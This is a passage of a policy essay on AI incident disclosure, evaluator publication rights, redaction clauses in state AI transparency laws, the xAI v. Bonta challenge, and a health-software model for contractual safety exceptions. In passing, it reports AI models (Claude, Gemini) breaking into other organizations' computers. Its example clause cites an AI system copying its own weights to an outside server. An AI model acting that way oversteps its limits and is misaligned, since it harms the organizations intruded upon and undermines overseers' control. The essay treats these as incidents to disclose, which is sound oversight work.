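Fischer and Presta write that the EU's AI Office has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. Outsiders know little about the investigation beyond the information requests the office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if it succeeds, the public may learn little from it, because reports under the EU code go only to authorities.

So far, companies that disclosed early have drawn official scrutiny early. Two days after Meta's announcement, Blunt Rochester wrote to Mark Zuckerberg questioning Meta's safeguards. Fifteen American states demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face breach be preserved, and California's attorney general is reportedly investigating it. The AI Office sent its requests to two companies that had come forward. Google faced no such public questions during the seven weeks it kept quiet. Developers' lawyers will notice this pattern,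 and regulators could change it by asking first about the delay when a company discloses late.

### Evaluators' right to publish

If a developer prefers not to disclose an incident, the outside evaluator may be the only other party that knows about it. Two agreements from the autumn of 2026 give some evaluators a right to publish.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff members would have access much like its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but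 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms are clearly better than a veto, because a blacked-out passage shows readers that something is missing. But "confidential information" in a standard contract covers nearly everything a company hasn't published, so a developer that applied the phrase literally could remove the most important finding. Anthropic's word "narrow" is a better safeguard, if the evaluator can contest redactions that are too broad. Evaluators should also be free to say whether a redaction changes the report's conclusion, so that readers can tell whether it removed a minor detail, such as a server address, or something important, such as an accident.

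Even if a developer can only *request* a delay, an evaluator that hopes to be invited back next year will accept most requests, so it would help to agree on a maximum delay beforehand. The range of subjects the evaluator may publish on also matters. Irregular's job was to measure how well models hack, but its most important finding of the year was that its own tests were leaking onto the internet. An evaluator that may publish only on the subject it was hired to study could be barred from disclosing such an accident, even if it could report the test scores.

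Evaluators with deep access can also tell the public whether a developer has fairly described evidence that should stay private. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organizations that Claude had broken into. It promised to release one, lightly redacted, and began talks with METR about a review with access to all of them. METR would need to be free to report that Anthropic's summary was unfair. If METR then read every transcript and reported that the summary was fair, the public would learn nearly as much as it would from the transcripts, and the hacked organizations would be no more exposed than before.

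Developers mainly object that they would let fewer evaluators in if evaluators had a stronger right to disclose their findings. The threat is credible because a developer can usually choose its evaluators, give them less time or a more restricted version of the model, or do the testing itself. A commercial evaluator that embarrassed one client could also lose its others. If developers denied evaluators access, accidents like these would come to light later than they did in 2026, or never.

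Recent experience makes the fear look exaggerated, at least for the best-known evaluators. After a summer of embarrassing disclosures, Anthropic gave METR both its deepest access and its strongest publication right, and OpenAI invited in four organizations that are allowed to publish. When AISI reported on GPT-5.6 Sol's conduct, OpenAI thanked it and said it looked forward to working with it further. But the developers chose METR and the four organizations themselves, and AISI is part of a government they would not want to offend. Anthropic's less trusted evaluators got less access and weaker publication rights, which suggests that both depend on trust. These cases don't show how a developer would treat a small firm that insisted on the same terms as METR.

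Shutting evaluators out is also getting harder. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have committed to controls and audits in a White House accord, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. A developer that has promised audits can't refuse every auditor, but it can look for an accommodating one. Evaluators could reduce the benefit of doing so by all insisting on the same minimum terms.

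At a minimum, an evaluator needs to be free to tell a hacked company at once that it has been hacked, and to publish after a short wait that an incident took place, when it happened, and how many clients it involved. It can leave out unreleased products, test scores and the details of safeguards, which developers have good reason to protect. A right this limited gives a developer little reason to turn evaluators away. If a developer still refuses, the evaluator learns before testing starts that the developer won't accept even this much disclosure.

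An agreement between one evaluator and one developer doesn't solve the problem Irregular had. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it found the same fault in both companies' models, Anthropic could ask only for narrow redactions while OpenAI asked for a delay, and a report about Claude alone might reveal that OpenAI had the problem too. In practice, METR would have to wait for the slower client before reporting on either. An evaluator can avoid this by telling all its clients on the same day and giving them a single date on which it will publish its own account, including the number of clients affected. Any developer that wants to disclose first can do so before then. If Irregular had done this on July 29, using OpenAI's later target of twelve business days, the date would have been August 14, the day it actually published its account without Google's case.

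## What AI transparency laws let developers withhold

The largest developers can also redact some information from the safety documents that California, New York and Illinois require them to write and publish. These documents are a frontier AI framework, which is a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks, and a summary of the developer's risk assessments when it releases a new model.

### The redaction clauses

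Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer may make redactions "necessary to protect the frontier developer's trade secrets" or its cybersecurity, to protect public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the removed text for five years.

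The word "necessary" limits how much a developer can remove. If deleting one sentence is enough to protect a testing method, the developer has no right to delete the whole page. The list of permitted grounds is also fairly short, and doesn't include embarrassment, fear of a lawsuit, or ordinary confidential business information such as a private price that isn't a trade secret. Where something is missing, readers should find a note such as "two paragraphs on how we filter test questions, removed to protect a trade secret". But the law doesn't set a minimum level of detail for the note or expressly give anyone outside the company a right to read what the developer removed.

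New York and Illinois copied this clause almost word for word. The differences lie in the provisions around it.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | The developer's trade secrets and cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other law | Same | Same |
| Explanation required | Character and justification, as far as secrecy allows | Same | Same |
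| What the framework must contain | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | As in California |
| Who has an express right to the full text | Nobody | Nobody, unless the regulator makes a rule | An independent auditor, from 2028 |

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act required developers to make their unredacted safety plans available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. The final text from the New York State Senate omits the access requirement, but it allows the state's new AI office to consider further reporting or publication requirements, including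 having developers send it their frameworks. The office could therefore restore some of the access by regulation.

The words "in detail" also make New York's law stricter. In California, a developer that wants to keep a testing method secret may be able to describe its approach in a few general sentences, but in New York it is more likely to have to write the details down, redact them and explain why.

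Illinois was the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Act (Illinois General Assembly), the auditor must receive the unredacted version of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer may make the auditor read this material on site, forbid notes and copies, and require confidentiality. The audit covers compliance with the section that contains the redaction clause, so the auditor should check whether each redaction was necessary.

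The developer then publishes the auditor's report, again with redactions, and the state receives the redacted copy. The Act also exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, although no provision entitles the state to one. Lawmakers may have expected some developers to provide theirs voluntarily.

Excessive redaction could still be illegal. In New York and Illinois, a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A framework with unjustified gaps is arguably not compliant. All three states also forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer reports nine tests that its model passed and deletes a tenth that the model failed, on the grounds that the tenth used a secret method. The remaining text might well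 mislead readers. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and an attorney general who hasn't seen the tenth test may never suspect a violation.

### Secrets that belong to somebody else

The clauses cover only the developer's own trade secrets, so it is unclear whether the developer may withhold those of its business partners. Suppose an evaluator has invented a test of whether a model can help a beginner grow a dangerous virus, and the developer has promised to keep the method secret. But the developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk.

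If an evaluator's test method is a trade secret, the developer can probably leave it out. Publishing the method without the evaluator's consent could be misappropriation, so the developer would have to redact it to comply with federal or state law. A developer licensed to use the method might also argue that the secret is partly its own, because the federal definition of an owner includes licensees. If the test involves viruses, public safety may be a sufficient ground for redaction by itself.

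The developer's position is weaker if only the contract makes the information confidential, as might be true of the evaluator's fee or its complaint that it had just four days for the test. The developer could argue that state contract law obliges it to keep its promises. A court should be reluctant to accept this, because developers could then expand the list of permitted redactions by signing more secrecy agreements. The Illinois Act also suggests that lawmakers distinguished trade secrets from other confidential business information. It lets developers impose security rules on auditors to protect "trade secrets and confidential business information", but the redaction clause mentions only trade secrets.

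A contract alone probably doesn't justify a redaction. If the statute requires a developer to publish something and none of its grounds for redaction applies, the standard contract exception for legally required disclosure should protect the developer, as long as it gives its partner any notice the contract requires.

However, the statutes seldom require anything that specific. SB 53 requires developers to summarize how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer could probably comply by writing "An outside firm tested the model for four days," without including the firm's name or its complaint. The framework doesn't have to discuss individual customers, so a clinic's logs are unlikely to appear in it.

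The first version of New York's law protected business partners more than the final one does. Its list of permitted redactions, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, covered trade secrets, without specifying whose, and "employee or customer privacy", which a developer might have used to hide a customer's name. The final law replaced this list with California's. The weaker protection for partners was probably a side effect of aligning the two laws, since nothing in the text suggests that lawmakers were thinking about suppliers or evaluators.

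### Writing less instead of redacting

A developer has to justify withholding information only if it wrote the information down and then redacted it. If it describes its methods in general terms from the start, it doesn't have to explain what it left out.

Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to train a model, including the sources or owners of the datasets, and makes no exception for trade secrets. The summaries published so far can still be broad. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources, such as public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI's summary also uses broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material.

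Summaries like these reveal little about individual suppliers. If a publisher has sold an archive to a developer under a secrecy clause, readers may learn that the developer has partners but not that the publisher is one of them. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok was trained on one of her drawings. A summary may tell her which dataset to check and when the data was collected, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

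Companies subject to SB 53 have a similar choice about detail. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) reports that they were unsure how to protect their trade secrets. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought SB 53 would be easier to comply with than an earlier bill, because the companies were basically already doing what it required. They had developed those practices while publishing voluntarily, when they could decide how much to reveal.

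The clause also covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. Google's statements about Gemini's break-ins and Anthropic's account of its own were voluntary. The clause therefore did not require Google to explain why it left out the model's version, or Anthropic to explain why it withheld most of its transcripts, though Anthropic did explain its decision.

Counting redactions is a poor way to measure secrecy. A framework with six redacted passages and a specific reason for each may be more informative than one with no redactions, because readers at least know what is missing and can ask for it.

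### What the EU gives authorities, deployers and the public

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose different amounts of information to different groups. The code of practice adds disclosure commitments for signatories that make the most capable models.

| Audience | What it receives | How secrets are protected |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities | Technical documentation on request; under the code, full safety frameworks and risk reports on each model | Officials must keep them confidential |
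| Deployers | Documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations | The developer may protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
| The public | A summary of the training data; under the code, some summaries of frameworks and risk reports | The developer may remove sensitive commercial information from the code's summaries |

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national regulators and others who apply the Act to protect the trade secrets and other confidential business information they receive, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The protection also covers other companies' secrets, such as those of a supplier whose data the developer describes in its technical documentation. But Article 78 concerns the handling of information under the Act, and doesn't give a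 developer a general reason to withhold a warning from the public.

Deployers are better placed than the public to get safety information. A clinic that builds a chatbot on a model should receive enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do. If the developer knows that the model confuses milligrams with micrograms, that is a limitation the documentation should cover. The developer would have trouble calling it a trade secret, because competitors gain little from knowing about it.

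The code's rule on publication is weaker. Companies that sign it agree to publish summaries of their frameworks and risk reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", which are the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The company first decides whether publishing a summary is necessary. It can then remove anything that would undermine its safeguards, as well as "sensitive commercial information". That phrase is broader than "trade secrets" and doesn't specify whose information, so it could cover an evaluator's fee, which California's clause probably wouldn't.

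The EU's AI Office receives the full documents, with redactions only where national security law requires them. European officials can therefore see much more than officials in California, but the European public may be entitled to less than the public there. The difference matters less for a developer that sells in both places, because Europeans can read whatever it publishes for California.

### Hattingh's exception for catastrophic risk

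Two weeks before California enacted SB 53, the legal scholar Julius Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, criticized the redaction clauses in the California, New York, Illinois and Michigan bills. His argument has five main premises:

1. Almost any valuable information that a company guards can be a trade secret. In AI, this could include instructions to a model, failed experiments, or the fact that a company has achieved a certain capability.
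2. The public needs some of this information to judge catastrophic risks. For example, a developer might invent a safety test so simple that rivals could copy it once they knew the basic idea. It could then lawfully redact the entire test, and readers couldn't tell whether the test was any good.
3. Companies also have an incentive to claim secrecy for information that doesn't qualify, because often only a court can settle the question.
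4. The bills had no procedure for contesting a redaction.
5. A developer's commercial interest shouldn't automatically outweigh the public's interest in being reasonably informed about catastrophic risks.

He therefore proposed barring developers from redacting information as a trade secret if disclosing it is "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about a model's catastrophic risks or the developer's plans for managing them. They could still redact it for another reason, such as public safety. He also proposed that the developer send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who would check them against the standard. If the attorney general objected, the developer could defend the redaction or suggest another way to inform the public, and would then publish a corrected document. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking already let the government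 challenge secrecy claims, and under the chemical rules members of the public can petition for a challenge.

The fourth premise is stronger now than when Hattingh wrote it. Then, every bill except California's let the attorney general request the unredacted safety plan. The final New York and Illinois laws dropped this right. Illinois kept its auditors, but Hattingh doubted that private auditors chosen by the developer, with much else to check, would have the interest or expertise to settle trade secret disputes.

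The second premise is true, but probably less often than his example suggests. A developer can usually say what a test measures and how the model scored without revealing how the test works. The exception would be more useful for results. If a developer treats its model's ability to help make a biological weapon as a trade secret, no wording can inform the public of that ability without revealing the secret.

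Hattingh argues that the exception would place little burden on developers because, unless somebody contested a redaction, it would apply only when the developer itself concluded that the public needed the secret and that no other wording would meet that need. This also weakens the proposal, because few developers will reach that conclusion voluntarily. He acknowledges that without a review procedure, the exception might do little to change what companies redact.

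His wording would cover a business partner's trade secrets as well as the developer's. The word "necessary" should normally keep an evaluator's private test questions confidential, because readers can understand a result without seeing the questions. The exception applies only to catastrophic risks in published safety plans, so it wouldn't help the parents of a child who received a wrong dose.

### Third parties instead of exceptions

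Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, agree that the public has a right to know about AI systems, but they oppose removing areas of significant public interest from trade-secret protection. They argue that such carve-outs are likely to be uncertain, over-inclusive and ineffective. They propose instead to involve third parties in transparency and to develop new forms of "public-interest stewardship".

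Hattingh's exception is narrower than an exception to trade-secret law as a whole, but it has some of the same problems. A developer deciding whether to spend a year on a new safety test can't know whether an attorney general will later decide that the public needs the method. It might choose a cheaper test that everybody already uses, which would be bad for safety. The exception could also be too broad, because it covers information about the developer's plans for managing catastrophic risks, which is nearly everything in a framework.

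Hattingh anticipated part of this objection. He suggested that a law could add specific rules to the general one, such as that model weights always stay secret and that developers must describe their testing techniques well enough for readers to assess them. These rules would make the exception more predictable, but they can't cover a danger nobody foresaw.

A third party can read a developer's whole file, including the secrets of suppliers and evaluators, and tell the public whether the published summary is fair, as METR might do with Anthropic's transcripts. The Illinois auditor has the necessary access, but the developer chooses and pays it, and its main task is to check compliance. A steward for the public would need more independence and the freedom to investigate questions that the public raises.

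This approach works less well if the third party finds the summary unfair and the developer refuses to change it. Somebody then needs the power to order disclosure, and the law needs a standard for when to use it, so a version of Hattingh's exception would still be useful. The best arrangement is probably to let an independent reviewer read the full text of every framework and order publication of a trade secret only if no summary would adequately inform the public. Developers would rarely lose a secret this way, and they could better predict the reviewer's decisions if it published its reasons each time.

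### When disclosure takes property

The US Constitution also limits what states can make developers disclose. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property.

Monsanto gave the EPA health and safety data to register its pesticides. Congress later allowed the agency to disclose some of that data. Whether disclosure would be a taking of Monsanto's property depended on what the government had promised when the company submitted the data.

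| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law provided then | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No specific promise of secrecy | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The EPA had to protect data that companies marked as trade secrets | It could be |
| After September 30, 1978 | Companies knew that the EPA could disclose the data | No |

Monsanto had what the Court called a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy only in the middle period. After 1978, it knew the conditions and chose to submit its data in return for permission to sell. The Court left the law in force and held that Monsanto could seek compensation for any taking, contrary to Hattingh's account that it struck down part of the law. A state may therefore be able to publish a trade secret if it is willing to pay compensation.

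*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) went further in protecting secrecy. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients in their products and let the state publish them if doing so could reduce risks to public health. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the disclosure provisions. According to Hattingh, Massachusetts had not explicitly promised secrecy, but the court inferred that the companies could reasonably expect it from the American tradition of letting them keep their ingredients secret.

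This is why he wants legislatures to act early. If, for ten years, AI laws let developers redact every trade secret, a developer could then argue that it had invested in reliance on those laws and that a stricter rule would take its property. An exception written now would prevent developers from expecting to keep every trade secret confidential.

New York's law lets its AI office consider further publication requirements, which gives developers notice, perhaps unintentionally, that the present rules may not last. SB 53 gives no such notice about publication. States can also make disclosure a condition of a benefit, such as registration or protection from certain lawsuits, so that it more closely resembles the bargain Monsanto accepted after 1978.

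The same reasoning gives a developer's business partners only limited protection. In *Monsanto*, the government had promised secrecy. A developer's promise to an evaluator doesn't bind the state, so the contract alone doesn't give the evaluator a reasonable expectation that the state will leave its methods secret. The evaluator could still point to the general protection of trade secrets, as Philip Morris did.

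### The challenge to AB 2013

A lawsuit over California's AB 2013 is testing these limits on AI developers. The law was enacted in September 2024 and required developers to publish their first summaries of training data by January 1, 2026. The summaries must cover 12 topics, including how many data points the datasets contain, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. The law applies to systems released since January 2022. It has no penalties of its own, so LawAI says California would probably enforce it through the state's unfair competition law.

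xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, as CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) recounts. In *xAI v. Bonta*, the company argues that the law takes its trade secrets, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague.

xAI's property claim against California has two versions. In the more aggressive one, xAI argues that the state is taking its secrets outright. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) reports knowing of nobody who has won a trade-secret case on that theory. The more conventional version requires the court to weigh the economic harm to xAI, the purpose of the law, and whether xAI reasonably expected secrecy.

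The economic harm from disclosure is hard to see, because if xAI has invented a better way to filter data, it can disclose that it filters its data without explaining how. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. That is plausible for an unusual source, such as a private archive of laboratory notebooks, but not for a category as broad as "public internet data".

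California's purpose is legitimate but less urgent than preventing mass deaths. Users can tell from the dates of the training data where a model's answers may be out of date, and researchers can use its sources to look for biases or deliberately planted data. Hattingh concedes that the public's interest in this information is less obvious than its interest in food ingredients, and that disclosure to regulators might satisfy part of that interest.

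*Monsanto* favors California on the question of expectations. The state never promised to keep training data secret, and developers have known about the law since September 2024. The models xAI built before then resemble Monsanto's data from before 1972, when there was no specific promise of secrecy. *Philip Morris* helps xAI more, because the company can appeal to America's long tradition of protecting trade secrets. Hattingh answers that no tradition protects high-level summaries of AI training data, and that California already requires companies to disclose chemicals in products such as cleaners and cookware. A list of a cigarette's ingredients is also much closer to a recipe than a broad description of datasets is. In addition, *Philip Morris* is a First Circuit decision, which California's courts don't have to follow.

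The law is most vulnerable where it applies to older models, because a developer can avoid future disclosures by leaving the California market but can't undo a release it made in 2023.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's training data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continues. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but not a likelihood, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. A company that wants a court to protect a secret will probably have to identify it, at least privately to the judge.

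The speech claim may matter more to other AI laws. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which a state can regulate more easily than political or artistic speech. xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) describes the company's argument on appeal that California had asserted only an interest in "consumer curiosity". MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports Bonta's answer that the law requires factual information to help people choose between products, which he called "classic commercial speech". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are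 Built* announced a brief supporting California on this point.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18, 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28. Bernal has paused the rest of the case during the appeal, and developers must still publish their summaries. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so even a win for California wouldn't settle whether it is constitutional.

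Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could undermine other disclosure laws. SB 53 and RAISE are fairly safe from property claims because they let developers redact trade secrets. Redaction is a weaker defense against speech claims because developers must still publish the rest of the document. SB 53 also requires developers to describe their own assessments of catastrophic risk, which takes more judgment than reporting a dataset's dates. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit sided with a social media company that objected to reporting how it defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. xAI's best chance of a broad victory is to persuade the court that AI disclosures are similar.

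If California's AB 2013 survives, data suppliers may lose the most. The law requires developers to disclose the sources or owners of their datasets and doesn't exempt trade secrets, so a developer could name a supplier despite a secrecy clause and rely on the contract's exception for legally required disclosure. For now, a developer that wants to protect its supplier can write "data from partnerships" and wait to see whether California accepts that description.

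## How to write the exception, with a worked case

The transparency laws govern what developers publish and mostly don't cover their contracts with other businesses. But a federal rule on health software bars vendors from enforcing contract terms that stop people from reporting dangers. That rule is a useful model for a safety exception in AI contracts.

### The rule for health software

Hospitals keep patients' charts in electronic health record software, and for years their contracts with vendors stopped them from discussing the software's faults. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, warned in 2011 that these "gag clauses" contributed to gaps in knowledge about the software's safety. Politico later obtained 11 contracts from hospitals that used six of the top vendors. Healthcare Dive reports that ten of the contracts blocked the hospitals from telling the public about problems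 and hazards. The vendors replied that they rarely invoked the clauses and used them only to protect intellectual property, according to HealthExec's *EHR contracts contain gag clauses for software problems, concerns*.

A clause can silence people even if nobody invokes it, because few doctors want to risk a lawsuit to find out what it covers. *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination* quotes a hospital's chief medical informatics officer whose vendor asked to approve every screenshot before publication. The vendor's document setting out these limits was also confidential.

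In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress made free communication a condition of federal certification, which hospitals look for when they buy software because some Medicare programs depend on it. MedStar Health's *Improving Electronic Health Record Usability and Safety Requires Transparency* recounts that in November 2018 a group of researchers was still calling the situation "a market failure". In May 2020, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program, published the rule implementing this condition.

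The eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications* prohibits a vendor from restricting communication about six subjects: its software's usability, its security, its ability to exchange data with other software, users' experiences with it, how people have used it, and the vendor's business practices in exchanging health information.

Some communications about these subjects have unqualified protection, so people may reveal "any information whatsoever", including confidential and proprietary information. This protection covers disclosures that the law requires. It also covers reports of hazards and unsafe conditions to government agencies, hospital accreditors, and patient safety organizations. People may also tell government agencies about cybersecurity threats or unlawful practices, and tell ONC or a certifying body that a vendor has broken the certification rules.

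For any other communication, such as a journal article or a warning to another hospital, the vendor may keep certain restrictions.

| What the vendor may restrict | Limits on the restriction |
|---|---|
| What its own employees and contractors say | An organization that builds software for itself can't silence employees who use it |
| Aspects of the software that users don't see | None specified |
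| Use or disclosure of intellectual property | No broader than necessary, and no ban on fair use of copyrighted material |
| Screenshots and video | The vendor may forbid alterations, except notes and resizing, and limit the amount to what the point requires |
| What people learn only by testing a product before release | Ends when the product goes on sale, except where another row applies |

This division suits AI well. A nurse could publish a screenshot of a dangerous answer, and the vendor could still keep its instructions to the model secret because users never see them. Someone who tested an unreleased product under a secrecy agreement could still report a hazard to a government agency, because the restrictions in the table don't apply to the protected reports.

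The rule sets no threshold of severity or evidence, and it doesn't require anyone to notify the vendor or wait before reporting. It can be this simple because the strongest protection covers only reports to bodies whose job is to sort serious hazards from trivial ones.

The communications condition would still help an AI developer only occasionally. ONC's *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022) explains that the condition applies only to certified health software, so it doesn't cover most chatbots. It stops vendors from silencing other people, but doesn't release a vendor from its own promises to a hospital. However, it protects "any person or entity", which should include the developer of a model inside a certified product. If the product's vendor had required the developer to sign a confidentiality agreement, the developer could still report a hazard in that product to a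 government agency.

Little is known about the rule's effects, and the best evidence is discouraging. Bapna, Miller and Ratwani found screenshots in 7.6 percent of journal articles about the usability and safety of health records before the rule and 7.5 percent afterward, according to the American Medical Association's page *Can physicians openly discuss EHR issues?* Articles take a long time to appear, so authors may have written some of the later ones while the gag clauses were still in force. Counting screenshots in journals also doesn't measure confidential reports to agencies, which the rule protects most. Even so, removing the legal obstacle seems to have changed people's behavior little.

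One reason may be that they didn't know. The AMA wants health systems, vendors and journal editors to teach people what the rule allows. Until vendors have removed every forbidden clause from their contracts, the rule requires them to notify customers each year that they won't enforce those clauses. ModMed's *Communication Condition of Certification Notice*, for example, lists the six subjects and refers customers to the federal rule for details. But a doctor with a worrying screenshot may never see such a notice. An AI contract should therefore state the permission in the confidentiality section, where people will look to check whether they may speak.

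### Its status in 2026

The rule appears to have survived a round of deregulation. The online version still included it on August 13, 2026, and in late October ONC finalized HTI-5, a broad cut to its certification program. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) addresses five of the conditions that vendors must meet, but not the one on communications. The proposal, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), didn't address that condition either. Congress created the condition by statute, so ONC probably couldn't abolish it alone.

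HTI-5 reduces what hospitals will learn from vendors. The rule cuts 14 of the certification program's 60 technical criteria and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). One of the revisions removes the requirement for "model cards" for predictive tools, which *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) compares to nutrition labels. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) counts 31 items on each card, including the tool's known risks, training data and performance. The requirement ends on December 28, along with the vendors' duty to manage the risks of these tools.

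From then on, a hospital will still be free to report a dangerous prediction, but it may know less about the tool that made it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 items in their purchase contracts, and again with every model update. A safety exception would belong in the same contracts, since a hospital with a right to know a tool's limitations will also want to know when the vendor discovers a new one.

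### What an exception has to settle

An exception that covers warnings to other businesses and the public has to settle more than the health rule does.

| Choice | Health software rule, for protected hazard reports | Suggestion for AI contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and likelihood | Any hazard | Serious harm, at a probability that justifies the precaution |
| Strength of evidence | No minimum | Credible evidence for a private warning, a confirmed result for most public ones |
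| Audience | Government, accreditation and patient safety bodies | Whoever can remove the danger, then anyone still exposed |
| Amount of detail | Anything | The hazard and the precaution, without the customer's files |
| Notice to the counterparty | None | Immediate |
| Deadline | None | Hours for a private warning, three days for a public one |
| Who decides | Whoever makes the report | Whoever gives the warning, but an independent reviewer if it would name the other company |
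| Protection | The vendor can't restrict the report | No liability for an honest and careful warning, even a mistaken one |

The parties have to weigh together how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how burdensome the precaution is. A one-in-a-hundred chance that a tool will misjudge heart attacks justifies calling the hospitals that use it, but a near certainty that it will misspell the hospitals' names doesn't.

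The best early evidence of danger often comes from records of how often people overrule the system. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, has a pilot program in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and that the figure rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed the rest. The public learned this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. The usual confidentiality clause may not let a developer study a customer's records for signs of danger, so an AI contract should allow it.

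Advance notice is more important in AI contracts than in the health rule. A hospital that reports its vendor's software to the government may prefer that the vendor not know beforehand. A developer that warns people about its customer's product is more likely to be the stronger party, and it may have blamed the wrong component. The customer should have a chance to correct the developer, but an objection must not extend the notice period, or the customer could block the warning by objecting.

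The hardest choice is who decides whether to disclose. An embarrassed customer can keep a hazard secret if its consent is required, while a developer with full control can use disclosure to punish a rival. A judge or regulator would be fairer but usually too slow. A sensible compromise is to let the developer give private warnings on its own judgment, since a mistake there does limited damage, and to require a quick decision from an independent reviewer before the developer publicly names another company.

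### A broad standard or a narrow list

The simplest exception is a broad standard, such as this:

> A party may disclose confidential information if disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to others.

An exception for "reasonably necessary" disclosures would cover dangers that nobody foresaw when the parties signed, but it would also cover some disclosures that it shouldn't. Suppose an accounting firm builds a tax assistant on a developer's model, and the developer is about to launch a tax assistant of its own. The developer finds several errors in the firm's logs that could cost users thousands of dollars. On launch day, it publishes the errors and names the firm. The errors are real and users are better off knowing about them, so the developer can argue that disclosure was reasonably necessary. But if the developer had called the firm privately a week earlier, the firm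 would have fixed the errors sooner. The wording gives the developer no reason to make that call. A more scrupulous developer, meanwhile, might stay silent because its lawyers can't tell what "reasonably necessary" covers.

A narrow list is more predictable:

> A party may disclose confidential information to a public authority if an AI system has caused a death or a hospital admission, has entered another organization's computers without permission, or has copied its own weights to an outside server.

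Lawyers can usually apply the list in an afternoon. But suppose a clinic's chatbot recommends ten times the right dose for a child, and a pharmacist corrects it before the child takes any. Other clinics use the same model, and some have no pharmacist. Because nobody has died or gone to the hospital, the list doesn't allow the developer to use the clinic's report. Even after a death, the list would let the developer tell only an authority.

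Adding near misses to the list would solve this case, but the list would later prove to have other gaps. Hattingh's proposal for the transparency laws pairs a general standard with specific rules, and contracts can do the same. The company would use the standard to judge whether a danger is serious enough to disclose, and fixed rules on notice, audience and detail would limit how it discloses.

### An illustrative clause

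The following clause is only an illustration. Lawyers would have to adapt it to the governing law and to the rest of the contract.

> 1. "Serious harm" means death, serious injury or illness, or loss of money a household needs for basic living costs.
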